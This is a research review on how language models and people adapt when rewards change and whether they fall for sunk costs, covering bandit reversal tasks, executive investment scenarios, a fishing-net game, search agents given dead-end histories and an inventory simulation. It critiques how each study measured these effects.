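| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
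| People | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models nearly always stayed with a planet after a win, and all switched after a loss less often than people did. People are not necessarily the right standard for judging this behavior, which Wang and colleagues call rigid. If the better planet changes every 12 rounds on average, and we leave out the settings in which the planets are equal, the current planet has a 0.89 chance of still being the better one next round after a run of wins. One loss lowers that chance to 0.64 and a second to 0.34, so a sensible player waits for the second loss before switching. In this task, that player would switch after roughly 30% of its losses. By this standard, Gemini and GPT-5.2 switched a little too rarely, and people switched too often. Gemini won about as many rounds as people on the random schedule.

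DeepSeek's play is much harder to defend. It won 84 rounds on the fixed schedule, where random choice would win 125 on average. Each round on the worse planet adds 60 to the regret measure. A player who never changed planets would therefore average about 480, because it would add nothing while its planet was better and 960 over 16 rounds while it was worse. DeepSeek's regret was 812, which suggests that it did change planets, but often so late that the other planet was no longer better.

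Wang and colleagues find it striking that the models kept choosing the previously better planet for longer on the random schedule but lost less. How they measure this persistence may explain part of the result. By definition, the count starts whenever one planet becomes clearly better, and it includes every consecutive choice of the planet that was better last time. On the random schedule, the same planet is better both times in about a quarter of cases, so staying with it is correct. The count must also continue past later changes, because DeepSeek's averages exceed 16 rounds, the longest any setting can last.

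Total wins are also a poor measure. The program changes the setting as soon as the player gets it right, so a player who adapts quickly faces more reversals than one who adapts slowly.

Wang and colleagues fitted separate learning rates for gains and losses. DeepSeek's rate for losses was only about 0.03. Gemini's two rates were nearly equal at about 0.25, so the strong optimism of Claude v1.3 is not a general trait of language models. GPT-5.2's rates were about 0.2 for gains and 0.1 for losses, while people's were 0.94 and 0.76. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, where rewards were fixed, the models' typical rates were between 0.09 and 0.33, and they almost always chose the option with the higher estimated value, so early luck can determine which option a model chooses for the rest of the game.

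Such rates are hard to compare between players, because the fit also estimates how consistently each player follows its learned values. After one win from a neutral start, the chance of repeating the choice depends on the product of the rate and this consistency. Gemini's rate of 0.25 and consistency of 7.4 give an 86% chance of repeating, as would a rate of 0.74 and a consistency of 2.5. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the rates as direct measurements, and add that a very high rate may result from fitting the model to a player that detects reversals.

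The learning rule cannot represent a reversal as a single event, so it has to unlearn one option and learn the other, result by result. A player that understands the task's structure can change all its responses at once. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports such a change in a task where the correct responses to several stimuli reverse together without notice. After one error, people and models in some sessions changed their responses to stimuli they had not yet seen in the new context, while in other sessions they relearned gradually.

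Models differ widely in how well they adapt when rewards change. *CogJev* (2026) tests models meant for quick decisions, using a bandit whose better arm reverses. Intern chose the new best arm in 42% of the first five rounds after a reversal and in 91% of rounds 15 to 19. Four other models still chose it in only 43% to 55% of those later rounds. Minitaur chose the same arm in all 800 rounds. The probability it gave to that arm varied between 0.56 and 0.93, so something in the game affected it, but never enough to change its choice. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur responded only weakly to a single reversal, and in some runs not at all, although its training data had included a similar task.

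### How fast to forget

For an arm that drifts, the best learning rate can be calculated. If Q is the variance of the drift per round, R is the variance of the noise and the player sees the arm every round, the Kalman filter's rate settles at

K = P / (P + R), where P = [Q + √(Q² + 4QR)] / 2.

If each reward has noise of 10 points, the best learning rate is about 0.10 when the average reward moves by about 1 point per round, and 0.39 when it moves by 5. If the average never moves, the learning rate should keep falling towards zero as results accumulate. A fitted rate of 0.25 might therefore be much too high, much too low or about right, depending on how noisy the rewards are and how much their average moves.

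In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) measured forgetting with a discount factor γ. At each new observation, the filter raises its current probabilities to the power γ, which flattens them, and then applies Bayes' rule. A γ of 1 means perfect memory. They gave small models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families 100 observations, with one unannounced change after the fiftieth. In one task a die began to favour a different face, and in the other the mean of a series of numbers dropped from 2 to −2.

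Weighting all observations equally works badly after the drop. After 25 observations from the new series, the average of all observations so far is still about 0.67, while the estimate with γ = 0.9 is already near −1.7. But discounting older observations limits precision, because even in a series that never changes, the estimate with γ = 0.9 is never more reliable than an average of about 19 observations.

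The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models systematically discount old evidence. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because every sequence contained a change. An ideal learner that noticed the change and discarded the earlier results would also have a best-fitting γ below 1. Fitting γ to sequences with no change would show whether the models discount old evidence even when nothing has changed. gpt-oss-20b had the opposite fault at low effort in the four-button task, where early results counted far more than late ones.

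Fast forgetting is an error when rewards are fixed and a rare result matters. Suppose an option gains 1 nine times out of ten and loses 10 otherwise. Its average is −0.1, so a safe option worth 0 is better, but a player who looks only at the latest result will take the risky one 90% of the time. In tasks with rare gains and losses, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models had a strong tendency to favour whichever option had just done best. People were more likely to change options after a rare result, sometimes switching to the option that had just lost 10.

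When a loss is certain proof of a reversal, the player should immediately discard what it has learned about which option is better. When rewards are noisy, a loss may be due to chance, so it can be worth waiting for another before switching. In a reversal task with reward chances of 75% and 25%, *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared rules that switch after a fixed number of unrewarded choices in a row, and switching after two earned the most. The best number of losses to wait for also depends on how often reversals happen. With Wang and colleagues' chances of 80% and 20%, two losses after a long winning run are enough to justify switching if reversals happen every 12 rounds on average, but it takes three if they happen every 100.

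The prompt can therefore change the right answer even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose a player in the last round has seen planet E win eight times and then lose twice, and has never tried planet V. If the prompt says only that the chances are fixed, E's expected chance of winning is 0.75 and V's is 0.5, so the player should choose E. If it says that one planet wins 80% of the time, the other 20%, and that they swap every 12 rounds on average, E's chance is 0.41 and V's is 0.59, so the player should choose V. A model that gives the same answer to both prompts is not using the information about how rewards change, even if its learning rate happens to suit one of them.

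## Sunk costs in investment scenarios and played-out tasks

A model that stays with an option after its rewards have dropped may just be slow to update, but people often stay because they have already paid for the option. That payment is a sunk cost, a past expense that nobody can recover, so it should not affect the next choice.

Write S for the amount already spent on a project, C for the cost of finishing it, V for its value when finished and W for the net value of the best alternative. Continuing yields V − C − S and quitting yields W − S. Since S appears in both, continuing is better whenever

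V − C > W.

Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a product that will bring in $5 million once it is finished, and has no better project. If finishing costs another $3 million, the company should finish, because doing so gains $2 million, even though the project as a whole loses $6 million. If finishing costs another $6 million, the company should stop, because finishing would lose another $1 million. The $8 million is already spent in both cases, so it should not affect the decision.

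Progress can still be a reason to continue, because it lowers C. The company in the first case has only $3 million left to pay because its earlier spending bought most of the product. A rival that had to pay the full $11 million would be right not to start.

The past can matter in other legitimate ways too. A project that has overrun its budget twice will probably do so again, which raises the estimate of C. In a bandit, the record of pulls on a bad arm is evidence about that arm, even though the lost reward is sunk. A manager who would lose their job by admitting a mistake faces a future loss. To show a sunk-cost error, an experimenter has to hold these factors fixed and change only the amount spent.

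Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the part meant to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the model gave the same answer to both prompts. Escalation of commitment ranked 21st of the 30 biases by average score, and GPT-4o scored 0.12. *CogBias* (2026) cites these results as a finding that language models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs, which is a stronger claim than they support.

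### An executive with $20 million to invest

The best-known escalation experiment is an investment task that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. People in his study were most likely to put more money into a failing division when they had chosen that division themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted the task for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025.

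The model plays a financial executive at a company with falling profits. It sees ten years of figures for two divisions and gives one of them $10 million for research. Five years later in the scenario, the chosen division has done well or badly, and the model has to divide $20 million between the two. In another version, a predecessor made the first investment, and the model plays a newly hired executive who makes only the second.

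Each combination ran 500 times. After good results, the model gave the previously funded division an average of $14.41 million if it had chosen the division itself and $14.19 million if the predecessor had. After bad results, it gave an average of $4.65 million to a division it had chosen and $5.18 million to one the predecessor had chosen. This $0.53 million difference is the opposite of escalation, in which the model would have given more to its own failed choice.

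This comparison tests the effect of personal responsibility but not of the earlier spending, because the company had already spent $10 million in both versions. Testing the effect of the spending would require another version with the same poor results but no earlier investment. The two versions also differ in pressure, because only the executive who made the first choice learns that senior management is watching closely and that their job depends on sound judgement. This might explain the slightly deeper cut.

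The model also advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed a plan for the next $20 million. These results are hard to interpret because Barkett and colleagues describe the same percentages both as support for the plan and as support for escalation. Under either interpretation, o4-mini never backed a plan to put more money into a failing division.

Behaviour changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly after their earlier investment. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 46.2% of 249 runs when one copy decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 runs when the two decided jointly as peers. In the matching condition with a single model, no run gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

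The figures behind this result are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money for the Consumer Products division as 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 between peers, exactly the same as the escalation rates. It gives the overall average as 0.487, but the groups are nearly equal in size, so the average should be about 0.73. The mistake may affect only the reported shares, but it leaves some doubt about what counted as escalation.

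Even if the rates are right, the earlier investment may not explain them. Two copies of a model that have to agree might settle on the same division for any reason both readily accept. An experimenter could test this by giving the pair the same financial figures without the earlier $10 million investment. If the pair still chose that division almost every time, sunk costs would have little to do with their agreement.

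### The executive with stock options

In the last study, o4-mini plays a vice-president of finance who has championed Division A for more than two decades. Division A is in decline while a competing division is gaining. The character owns stock options that depend on Division A, could lose their job and reputation, is going through a divorce, and has a child's college tuition to pay. The model has to divide $50 million between the two divisions, and over 2,000 runs it gave Division A an average of 69%, or about $34.5 million.

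Barkett and colleagues conclude that pressure and identity can overwhelm the model's otherwise rational tendencies. But the stock options give the character a reason to fund Division A regardless of past spending. Suppose each $1 million moved to Division A costs the company $200,000 in future profit and adds $30,000 to the value of the character's options. An executive would give the division nothing if they cared only about the company, and everything if they cared only about their own finances. Either decision would be based entirely on future outcomes, and the model is instructed to play someone with both interests.

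The study also has no control condition. Barkett and colleagues compare the 69% with an even split, but the task gives no reason to treat 50% as the correct share. A useful control would keep the options, the divorce and the tuition but make the executive new to the company. If the model still gave Division A about 69%, the two decades of support would not be the reason. Tying the options to the whole company instead would show how much of the effect came from the conflict of interest.

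The 2,000 runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least about half of the runs ended in one of two answers.

### A null result and the problem of famous experiments

Staw's study and its successors appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognise the experiment and either reproduce the human behaviour or avoid the fallacy. Bose (2026) designed tests to detect this kind of recognition in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. The sunk-cost test used gpt-oss-120B, a larger version of the gpt-oss-20b model used in the four-button task.

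The model decides whether to continue a project, and the prompt either includes a sentence about earlier investment or leaves it out. The size of the effect is the difference between the two rates of continuing, which is about 35 percentage points in people. Bose varied the prompt in three other ways. It either names the psychological effect under study or presents the task as routine. It uses either the textbook scenario or an invented project with the same structure. Finally, it includes a sentence that makes the model agreeable, a sentence that makes it sceptical, or neither.

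This gives 12 combinations, with 160 responses in each. The effect was exactly zero in nine of them and never larger than 1.9 points in either direction.

Naming an experiment in the prompt can change gpt-oss-120B's behaviour a great deal. Bose also ran Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which several scripted participants all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. With no personality sentence in the prompt, the model never went along with them when the textbook task was presented as routine, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct length. Naming the sunk-cost effect had no similar effect, so the model was evidently not acting out the textbook result in the sunk-cost scenarios.

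The check works less well in the other direction. All four versions share a recognisable structure, in which someone has put money into a project that now looks bad. A model that has learned to ignore sunk costs could identify the problem in every version, whatever the project is called. A model arguably needs that knowledge to make good decisions, but identifying the problem in these versions does not show that it would use the knowledge when no sentence in the prompt draws attention to the past spending.

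The scenario was also easy, since, according to the prompt, continuing has poor prospects and abandoning the project is more cost-effective. Suppose that mentioning the investment multiplies the odds of continuing by 2.7. That would raise a 50% rate of continuing to 73%, but it would raise a 0.1% rate only to 0.27%, a change that a test with 160 responses would almost certainly miss. A scenario with evenly matched options would be a more sensitive test. The null result also comes from one model and one scenario of each kind, though Bose notes that another recent study of eight models found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

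### Filling a fishing net

In a longer task, the player builds up the investment through its own choices and loses real progress by abandoning it. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) created such a task for people in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and earns one point for each full net. Each round, the player sees how many of each animal are on offer and takes one kind. A net can hold only one kind, so switching to another empties it. The offers drift slowly, but each has a 10% chance per round of a large jump up or down.

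A good player considers how many animals are already in the net, but not how many rounds it took to collect them. Suppose a full net holds 33 animals and the offers stay at 2 crabs or 5 octopuses per round. With 20 crabs in the net, finishing takes 7 more rounds, the same as starting again with octopuses. With 25 crabs, finishing takes only 4 rounds, so the player should stay. With 10 crabs, it takes 12, so the player should switch.

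Because the offers in the game keep changing, Holton and colleagues used tree search to calculate the value of abandoning the current net. The program generates possible sequences of future offers, calculates how soon staying or switching would fill a net, and averages the results. The value is positive when switching is better and negative when staying is better.

A player's indifference point is the value of abandonment at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch. An optimal agent's indifference point is 0. A player with a positive indifference point stays too long, and one with a negative indifference point switches too soon.

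People became more persistent as the net filled, beyond what the value of its contents could justify. Holton and colleagues linked this to attention, since people who focused more on the animal they were collecting also stayed with it longer. As the net filled, people lost more sensitivity to good offers for other animals than to a collapse in the current offer. Overcommitment in people may therefore come partly from not noticing alternatives, which requires no reasoning about what they have already spent.

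In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and ran each of five models 40 times. The sample prompt gives the player 300 rounds. The last column in the table gives the share of switches that went to the best alternative, counting only switches made when at least one other animal was a better choice than the current one. This measures the quality of a switch separately from its timing. A player choosing at random between the two other animals would score 50%.

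| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it almost never switched. It gave up its chosen animal in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each, so its indifference point is in theory infinite.

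The separate score helps show that GPT-5's problem was timing. When it switched, it chose about as well as people did, but it waited too long to switch and filled about two fewer nets than they did. Gemini also stayed too long but filled as many nets as people did. Molinaro and colleagues caution that Gemini may have learned from the original study's public data.

Qwen stayed about as long as people but filled 4.5 fewer nets. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that its poorer choices after switching may explain the gap. Its decisions to switch may also have been less consistent, which an indifference point doesn't measure. Suppose two players both have an indifference point of 2.5, but the first responds strongly to the value of switching and the second only weakly (slopes of 2 and 0.3 in a logistic curve). When switching has a value of −2, and is therefore a mistake, the first player almost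 never switches, while the second switches 21% of the time and loses the contents of its net.

GPT-5's 4.55 came from answers given at its minimal reasoning effort. Molinaro and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning only in their main task, the potion-making game, where it raised GPT-5's success rate but left its choice of potions largely unchanged. The fishing game requires thinking several offers ahead, so more reasoning could well help there.

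Tree search isn't quite a fair reference either, because it uses the exact rules by which offers move, while the models are told only that offers change gradually and sometimes jump dramatically. A player who overestimates how often offers jump has some reason to stay, since a better offer elsewhere may not last and a poor current offer may soon recover. Asking the models to predict the next few offers would show whether they overestimate how often jumps happen.

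A mistaken forecast probably doesn't explain behaviour as extreme as Claude's. A simple way to test the sunk-cost explanation is to look at what Claude chooses when its net is empty. After filling a net, the player starts a new one and can take any animal without losing anything. If Claude still chose the same animal, its preference couldn't depend on the contents of the net.

### Search agents that inherit a dead end

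*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses a record of earlier work as the investment. An agent answers questions about an invented world by searching a small collection of documents. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead from the event to the curator and then to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee to a different person and company, and never connects to the answer.

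Before the agent starts, its conversation history contains ten searches along the wrong trail and their results. The agent did not make these searches, but they appear as its own. A final message tells it to continue from where it left off, and the agent then has 12 searches or document readings of its own. Xiao and Yu count a switch if at least one of those searches returns mostly documents from the right trail.

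A long history might make an agent search less well regardless of its content, so the control is a neutral history with the same number of searches and nearly the same length, but with results that concern neither trail. The table compares how often the agent switched after each history, with 194 to 200 questions per row. The last column comes from a further experiment on ownership, where a positive number means the agent switched more often after someone else's work than after its own.

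| Model | Switched, neutral history | Switched, dead-end history | Other's work minus own, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | −3.0 |
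| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | −8.0 |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, which amounts to seven questions out of 197. Qwen3-Next had a much larger drop than the rest, 63.5 points beyond the 13 it lost with the neutral history.

The control rules out length as the whole explanation, but the two histories also differ in content. The dead end concerns the event in the question and arrives at a company, which an agent might mistake for the answer. If the agent then answers without searching further, it counts as not having switched, but it could have made that error by misreading the evidence, without any influence from past effort. The instruction to continue from where it left off also gives a definite direction only to an agent with the dead-end history. Xiao and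 Yu could separate these explanations by adding a last entry saying that the trail has led nowhere.

In the ownership experiment, a short text summarized the earlier searches and attributed them either to the agent itself or to a previous assistant. People escalate more when they were responsible for the first decision. No model showed a detectable difference, and Qwen3-Next's estimate was in the opposite direction, with less switching after the previous assistant's searches. This is some evidence that the models don't engage in the kind of self-justification that Staw studied. However, several of the differences are exactly zero, which could mean that those models nearly always switched in both versions, leaving no room for an effect. The text summary also differs from the record of searches in the main experiment, so ownership might still matter there.

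In an exploratory version, agents did the work themselves. The program steered their first five searches towards the dead end, then let them search freely. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached a free search, and it switched in 96% of those. The other runs may have ended early because the agent was satisfied with a wrong answer or had given up, so the high rate doesn't show that Qwen3-Next is less persistent with its own work. This version also has no neutral comparison.

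### Sunk-cost reasoning or repetition

An agent that reasons from sunk costs stays with an option because of what it has already spent on it. A language model could also stay because it tends to continue whatever pattern is in its context, as with the frequency bias in Gemma's button choices. Both tendencies would make a model switch less after a longer history, so the drop in switching could come from either.

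Some details fit repetition better than a sunk-cost effect. Qwen3-Next already switched much less after only two dead-end steps, a small investment. The inherited steps also did not count towards the agent's 12 actions, and it could change direction without giving anything up.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive in the potion game, where a player also loses nothing by switching potions. With the temperature at 0, it chose the same potion as in the previous round 97% of the time, although it got the recipe right in only 6% of rounds. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. Claude had ample time to try all 12, so it must have spent many rounds repeating failed recipes. Molinaro and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 also tended to repeat potions and ingredients, whether or not they worked, when it played the original game on a web page.

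An agent might also persist because it doesn't realise that its efforts are failing. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by giving agents a search tool that sometimes stopped working and returned irrelevant paragraphs. After each result, they asked the agent, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. Where they recorded these judgements, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to give an answer on no more than 7% of questions. When the experimenters forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, but it answered only one of them when left to decide for itself.

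The agents had a limit of eight actions, which the basic prompt didn't mention. When Zhang and colleagues stated the limit and added that an unanswered question counted as wrong, the smaller models mostly answered on the last possible action. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. By the eighth action they had made the same number of searches under both limits, so the searches already made can't explain why they stopped under one limit and continued under the other.

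When Zhang and colleagues added a backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and more costly, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. Their earlier persistence with the first tool may therefore have come from reluctance to answer without evidence rather than attachment to that tool. Reluctance to answer is a weaker explanation for Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, because it had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action.

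An experimenter could separate the effects of sunk costs and repetition by varying the price of the earlier steps independently of their number. One agent would inherit a single search that had cost 100 credits, and another would inherit ten free searches along the same trail, with the same information in both histories. If sunk costs drive persistence, the first agent should persist more, and if repetition does, the second should.

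The fishing game allows a similar test. The prompt in each round lists the contents of the net, the current offers, the number of rounds left and every earlier choice. An experimenter could replace the list of earlier choices with a short description of how the offers have changed. Claude would still see what it would lose by switching, but it would no longer see a long run of "crab". If it then began to switch when a better offer appeared, the repeated choices in its context would be the more likely cause of its earlier persistence.

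## An inventory task with hidden disruptions

An agent that persists with a failing plan may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed it and continued anyway. Deb and Krishnan built STOCKTAKE, released in July 2026, to measure these two failures separately. It simulates an importing business in which the conditions that drive costs are hidden from the model, which must explain every decision in writing.

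### Twenty-six weekly orders

The model places orders for a European importer that ships one product from Asia. The importer starts with 80 units, and customers want about 20 a week. The goal is to minimize total cost over 26 weeks. Each week the model reads a report and orders between 0 and 100 units. Shipping through the Suez Canal takes three weeks at a base price of $4 per unit, and the route around the Cape of Good Hope takes four weeks at $6.

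Each unit in stock or at sea costs $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The model can fly in up to 20 units a week at $15 each, which arrive the following week. It can also lock in the current freight rate for several weeks, pay $40 to inspect a delivery, or buy nearly certain information about the canal ($30) or its usual supplier ($25).

Six hidden processes move between normal and troubled states with fixed probabilities. The model sees only their symptoms.

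| Process | Disruptions | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Promotion, seasonal rise, lasting decline | Noisy sales figures and forecast |
| Supplier | Ships nothing, or closes for good | A flattering punctuality score, and how much of each order shipped |
| Freight | Rates rise to four times normal | Noisy price index and outlook |
| Port | Congestion or a customs hold | Waiting time for ships |
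| Quality | 6% of units are defective | Noisy inspection grade |
| Canal | Suez closes | Ship counts and a press bulletin |

The simulation moves to the next week only when the model submits its order with a written reason. Afterwards, another model, GPT-5 mini, reads each reason and lists the processes it describes as current problems. Deb and Krishnan compare these lists with the true states. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a disruption and the first reason that names it. The knowing-doing rate is the share of correctly diagnosed weeks in which the importer still ran short of stock, so a lower rate looks better.

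### References that see too much

Other business simulations compare models with a policy that has information the models lack. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models ran a supermarket for 180 days. The best model, GPT-5.5, finished with a net worth of 24,351, against 131,510 for a policy that reads fields inside the simulator. The reference policy in *FM-Bench* (2026), a football management game, calculates the lowest price each seller will accept and bids that amount.

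A shortfall against a policy that can see the hidden disruptions combines two losses. Suppose the port is blocked with probability 0.6, and a blocked port would leave the importer 20 units short. Flying in 20 units costs $300. Doing nothing costs $400 if the port is blocked and nothing otherwise, or $240 on average. A policy that can see whether the port is blocked flies the units in only when it is, which costs $180 on average.

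An agent that always uses air freight pays $120 more than the all-seeing policy. Half of that comes from not being able to see the port, and no choice based on the available evidence could have saved it. The other $60 comes from choosing air freight when waiting was better. Comparing the agent with the all-seeing policy gives only the total, so it can't distinguish an agent that lacked information from one that had it but didn't act on it.

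Okcu and colleagues split regret in their maze in the same way, into the gap between belief and action and the value of knowing the true state. After reasoning, the belief-action gap fell by about 0.20, but the estimated value of knowing the state rose by 0.100, so total regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. Comparing the model only with an agent that knows the true state would therefore have missed half of the improvement.

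### A reference with the same weekly report

Deb and Krishnan's reference policy receives the same observations as the model and has no access to the hidden states. For each process, a program keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it each week with Bayes' rule. It then samples about 200 possible futures, simulates a short list of actions in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost.

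The canal shows how the updating works. When trouble is brewing there, the canal closes the following week with probability 0.50 and produces a false alarm with probability 0.20. Both cause the same crash in ship counts, so after a crash the probability of a real closure is

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) = 71%.

A week later, the counts recover if the alarm was false and stay low if it was not.

This reference is fair in its observations, but it isn't optimal. It chooses from only three order sizes (nothing, four weeks' demand or six weeks' demand) and assumes that orders in later weeks will follow a simple rule. It also never buys information about the canal or the supplier, which the models may do.

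At the other end of the scale is a floor policy that ignores every symptom. Each week, it orders enough to bring its stock plus the units on their way up to about 93. That covers four weeks of normal demand and a margin of 13 units. The skill score places a model between the two policies:

skill = (floor cost − agent cost) / (floor cost − reference cost).

A score of 0 matches the floor and 1 matches the reference. Deb and Krishnan used 50 seeds, each of which fixes one sequence of hidden events for every player. On seed 1, the floor policy cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet's score was

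(9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26.

### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

All four models named most of the 283 disruptions, usually in the week they began.

| Model | Mean skill | Median skill | Cheaper than floor | Disruptions named | Detection lag, weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 seeds | 88% | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 88% | 0.42 |
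| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 87% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 84% | 0.32 |

Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignores all symptoms, although they were slightly faster than the others to report a disruption. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail on this task mostly in control, meaning the choice of action, rather than in working out the hidden state.

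The negative averages are sensitive to seeds where the floor and the reference are close, because the score divides by the gap between them. Spending $700 more than the floor gives a score of −0.32 on seed 1, but −1 on a seed where the gap is only $700. Three seeds have gaps below $700, and Deb and Krishnan exclude a fourth seed from the averages because the floor beat the reference on it. DeepSeek's median score is above zero and it beat the floor on more than half of the seeds, so a minority of expensive failures pulled its mean down.

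### A blocked port and a closed canal

Deb and Krishnan illustrate under-response with Sonnet's game on seed 1, where congestion blocked the port in weeks 17 to 24. In week 16, Sonnet noted the long waiting time and skipped its sea order, hoping conditions would ease. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It still ordered nothing by sea, because it had 104 units in transit and "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline", but those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. Sonnet ended four weeks in a row with no stock, and each of those weeks cost $660 to $823.

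However, the refusal to order in week 22 was probably correct. A new order through Suez would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, when the port cleared and the 104 trapped units all landed. Customers would want only about 60 units in the last two weeks of the game.

Only air freight could have brought in new stock sooner. It cost $15 a unit, compared with $20 for a lost sale, so it could have saved at most $100 a week. Even if Sonnet used no air freight during those four weeks, that accounts for at most $400 of its $1,607 shortfall against the reference. The rest must come from other decisions, perhaps including some made before the blockage, since a Suez order had to leave by week 13 to arrive before it.

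Sonnet's mistake about the trapped units may also have come from the instructions. According to the prompt, a blocked port holds arrivals for a week, but in this game the units stayed trapped until the congestion ended. A model can recognise that ordered stock will not arrive as planned. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a case in which a standard algorithm counted 936 units as on their way and recommended ordering nothing. The language model inferred that some orders had been lost, cut the count to 390 and ordered 210 more.

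DeepSeek's game on seed 25 is an example of over-response. The canal closed for weeks 4 and 5. Within two weeks of diagnosing the closure, DeepSeek had locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flown in units and ordered another 80 by sea, on top of 117 already in transit. Those 197 units would last almost ten weeks at normal demand, and they cost $197 a week to hold. The costs continued after the canal reopened, and DeepSeek finished with a skill score of −1.45.

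Deb and Krishnan find no detection error in either game, but DeepSeek's reasoning may have been overconfident. In week 4, the first week of the closure, its reasoning described the disruption as "confirmed" because ship counts had crashed, but that week's counts cannot distinguish a closure from a false alarm. Unless DeepSeek had bought a briefing, it should have assigned a 71% probability to a closure. The grader only checks whether the text names the canal as a problem, so it would count the diagnosis as correct even if it was overconfident.

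### Why the knowing-doing rate cannot rank models

Stockouts were more common in the weeks that models diagnosed than in those they missed.

| Model | Stockouts, diagnosed weeks (knowing-doing rate) | Stockouts, missed weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |

Severe disruptions are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. The weeks in which a disruption was diagnosed were therefore harder to begin with, and the diagnosis did not cause the shortages.

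This makes the rate depend on which disruptions a model names. Suppose two models manage stock identically through 100 weeks with severe disruptions and 100 with mild ones, and run out of stock in 40% of the severe weeks and 10% of the mild ones. If the first model names only the severe disruptions and the second names all of them, their knowing-doing rates are 40% and 25%. The second model looks better at acting on the disruptions it names, although both had 50 stockouts.

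A model can also lower its stockout rate by buying far too much. Grok had the lowest rate of the four and spent more than the floor on most seeds. The rate measures an outcome that an order placed three weeks earlier may have decided, whereas Schmied and colleagues' bandit test scored the model's choice. When congestion begins unexpectedly, a model can diagnose it at once and still be unable to restock that week. The reference policy's stockout rate in the same weeks would show how many of these shortages a competent player could have prevented.

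### Whether the failures lie in control

The reference and the models get the same observations, so hidden observations cannot explain the models' lower scores. But the reference also uses the simulation's true probabilities, while the models get only a description in words. They are told that a closure and a false alarm look identical for a week, but not the 0.50 and 0.20 needed to calculate the 71%. Trouble begins to develop at the canal at most about twice per game on average, so a player has almost no chance to learn these numbers by playing. A model could therefore make the best use of what it was told and still score below 1.

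Naming a disruption also requires much less knowledge than responding to it. The grader uses the label "port" both for a customs hold, which lasts about a week, and for congestion, which lasts 4.9 weeks on average under the true probabilities. With two weeks of stock left, the importer can wait out a customs hold but usually not congestion. A model that writes "port congestion" but predicts that it will clear next week gets the label right despite making a poor forecast.

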